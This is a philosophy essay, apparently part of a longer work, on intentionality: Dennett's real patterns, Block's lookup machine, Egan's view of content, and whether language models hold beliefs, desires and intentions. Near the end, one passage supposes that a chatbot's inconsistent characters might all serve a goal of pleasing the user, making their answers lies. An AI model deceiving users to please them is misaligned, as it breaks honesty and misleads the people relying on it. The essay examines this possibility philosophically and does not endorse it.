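Anyone who takes the intentional stance towards something has beliefs about it. If states are about things only because an interpreter treats them that way, the interpreter's beliefs need a second interpreter, and so on. If the first interpreter's beliefs don't need one, they have original intentionality. This regress is most damaging if beliefs are useful fictions, because a fiction needs someone to make it up. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore read the interpretationist consensus that Dennett described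 in much this way, as the view that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, but we can't manage in practice without talking about them.

Dennett argued in *True Believers* that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who can use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares by phone. They would still miss something real if they didn't notice that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

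*Real Patterns* makes this idea more precise. Dennett takes a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, with alternating black and white bars that are each ten dots wide. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. A much shorter message could describe the bars and then list the few dots that don't fit. By his definition, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If a random quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, the picture takes about 730 bits by Shannon's measure, so the bars are still a real pattern. If half are wrong, no method will on average use fewer than 900 bits, so the pattern is gone.

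The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a more elaborate case. Its grid consists of cells that are on or off, and one rule determines what happens next. A cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. In principle, someone could arrange roughly 10¹³ cells into a computer that played chess against itself. An observer who could see every cell could use the rule to predict the whole grid perfectly. But if she realised that the cells were playing chess, she could work out White's likely next move in her head, without calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

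This answers the regress because a shorter description can exist even if nobody ever gives it, so a person can have beliefs without an interpreter. But it also makes Dennett's view harder to distinguish from his opponents'. If the patterns exist without an interpreter, believing something seems to be an ordinary fact about a person.

Dennett's view differs from a belief in original intentionality mainly in allowing several patterns to be real at once. He imagines two gamblers betting on the next item in a series. One uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and expects few. Both get rich, and he sees no reason to say that only one has found the true pattern. Two interpretations of a person might likewise predict her behaviour equally well while crediting her with different beliefs. A defender of original intentionality will say that she has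 one set of beliefs and not the other, and may add that describing someone's behaviour neatly in terms of horses is not the same as her thinking of a horse.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism and offers a stricter test. A physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could translate its states into that pattern. The test should exclude Searle's wall, because a program that translated the wall's states into the steps of a word processor would have to contain those steps itself.

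### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold an hour of sensible conversation by text. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine is as easy to interpret from its replies alone as an intelligent person is. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. If he was right, successful prediction from outside is not enough for having beliefs.

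Nobody could build this machine. If there were 10,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation in which the user spoke 25 times could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that talks this well must work some other way. Dennett argued more generally that being predictable across many situations severely constrains what goes on inside a system. This is a good reason to treat conversation as evidence of belief, but it doesn't answer Block. Block was attacking the claim that believing is nothing more than being predictable in this way, which implies that the machine would have beliefs if it existed.

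Experiments that change a system's internal states suggest that the machine lacks a single state affecting everything it says about Paris. Changing one entry in its list would alter one reply in one conversation, so no single change could make it consistently mistaken about Paris. If a system had a belief about Paris, we would expect many different replies to depend on the same state. An interpretationist could add this requirement, but then beliefs would no longer depend on behaviour alone.

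Language models don't work like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner point out that the models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited and they also write text that isn't in their training data. Block's example still matters for judging them, because we can't tell from a fluent conversation alone how a model produced it.

### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan agrees that what happens inside matters, but gives content a much smaller role in explaining it. On her view, a computational theory of the mind identifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, an early stage of processing applies a mathematical filter to the pattern of light on the retina to help find places where brightness changes sharply. Scientists then say that the resulting states represent edges, because such changes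 in our surroundings often come from the edges of objects. Egan calls this content a gloss. It connects the mathematics with the ability scientists want to explain, in this case seeing, but is not part of the mechanism. If the same mechanism operated somewhere sharp changes in brightness had a different cause, a different gloss would be appropriate.

This removes much of the dispute between Neander and Shea over the frog. They want to explain different things, so each can use a different gloss without either being wrong.

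Egan's view also gives an unusual answer to whom the information is for. The frog uses the state, but the state's being *about a fly* helps only the scientist, who is trying to understand the frog. This does not affect the first reading of "for the system", on which the system uses the information. The second reading is harder to defend, because a state can be wrong only if it has content, and on Egan's view that content depends partly on the scientist's purposes. The frog has still swallowed a pellet and is still hungry, whatever those purposes are.

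The regress could return here, because a scientist's purposes are themselves about something. If their aboutness is also a gloss, it depends on the purposes of someone else. Egan can avoid this if her account applies only to the states that cognitive science posits inside the brain. But then it doesn't explain how the scientists' own thoughts come to be about anything.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions in language models

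Views like Dennett's are called interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that a system doesn't need consciousness or intelligence to qualify, and that very simple creatures may do so. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the view attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

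In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that chatbots have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretationists define a belief, but only stipulates what the new word means and does not offer a theory of belief. The term is convenient for describing what chatbots do. We can say that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without accepting interpretationism, and leave open whether a belief is anything more than a quasi-belief.

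Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), test language models against existing theories. They first ask whether the models represent the world, and look for internal states that carry information about it, affect the output, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They think language models meet all five conditions. Their evidence includes Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board researchers could read with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the model did equally well on those games. In another experiment, a network learning a kind of arithmetic first memorised its examples, then developed a general method and dropped what it had memorised.

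To have beliefs and desires, a system needs stable dispositions to act as well as representations. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A language model may be able to act only by producing text, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this an obstacle, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs.

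Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. Better evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests, and change their approach when something fails.

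| State | What would count | Evidence in favour | Reasons for doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | The five conditions above | Othello-GPT and similar experiments | Most training is on text alone | Strong evidence that models have them |
| Beliefs | Views on which the system's actions make sense | Agents act on the current state of a program's code | Answers change with the wording, and sessions may start afresh | Open |
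| Desires | Goals that its actions promote | Agents keep working towards what a user asked for | The user sets the goals, and training adds a patchwork of others | Open |
| Intentions | Plans that guide its actions | Agents write plans and follow them | Plans may not survive small changes to the prompt | Open |

The doubts in the table are not equally serious. People also adopt goals that others give them, and an employee assigned a report can really want to finish it. Some chatbots now save notes between conversations, so starting afresh is not essential to the technology. Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, and Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

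They expect the question to be easier for people who, like Fodor, think that beliefs are inner states with the right role, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But a state that guides behaviour when a prompt is worded one way and not another may not have that role. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that looking for representations inside a model can't replace studying what the model does.

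### One model, many characters

A language model can answer as a cautious doctor in one conversation and as a pirate in another. We can predict the pirate's replies well by taking the intentional stance and crediting him with a desire for gold. We can predict the behaviour of a character in a novel the same way, though nobody thinks the character has beliefs. The novel has an author, who has beliefs of her own and decides what the character says, but the doctor and the pirate may be produced only by a network that is equally disposed to continue as either.

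The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with a guessing game. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Unlike a person playing honestly, the chatbot apparently had no particular object in mind while answering, although an observer would have predicted its answers quite well by assuming that it did.

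Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poem. Chalmers similarly thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model or the hardware. Separate agents would account for differences between conversations, but not for differences within one. A user can ask for a debate between a doctor and a pirate in the same conversation, and the guessing game goes wrong within a single reply.

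Alternatively, all the characters might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The inconsistent answers would then be lies rather than evidence that the model has no beliefs. This could be true, but behaviour alone can't refute it if every inconsistency can count as a lie. To support this explanation, researchers would have to find a state inside the model that stays the same while the characters change, and show that it affects what the characters say.

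Dennett's theory can accept that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a system believes. He thought this was true of people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory views, and he could say the same of a chatbot that has not settled on an object. A coding agent that works steadily on one program for hours is a much better candidate for having beliefs about that program. If original aboutness exists, however, there should be a fact about it in both cases, and more skilful interpretation would not necessarily reveal that fact.

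The cleaning robot's owner can predict its drive to the empty corner by assuming it believes the charger is there. Anyone who knows its program can make the same prediction from its six memory cells with hardly more effort. On Dennett's view, the robot therefore has a belief in about as minimal a sense as a thermostat does, and there is no further fact about whether the cells are really about the charger.
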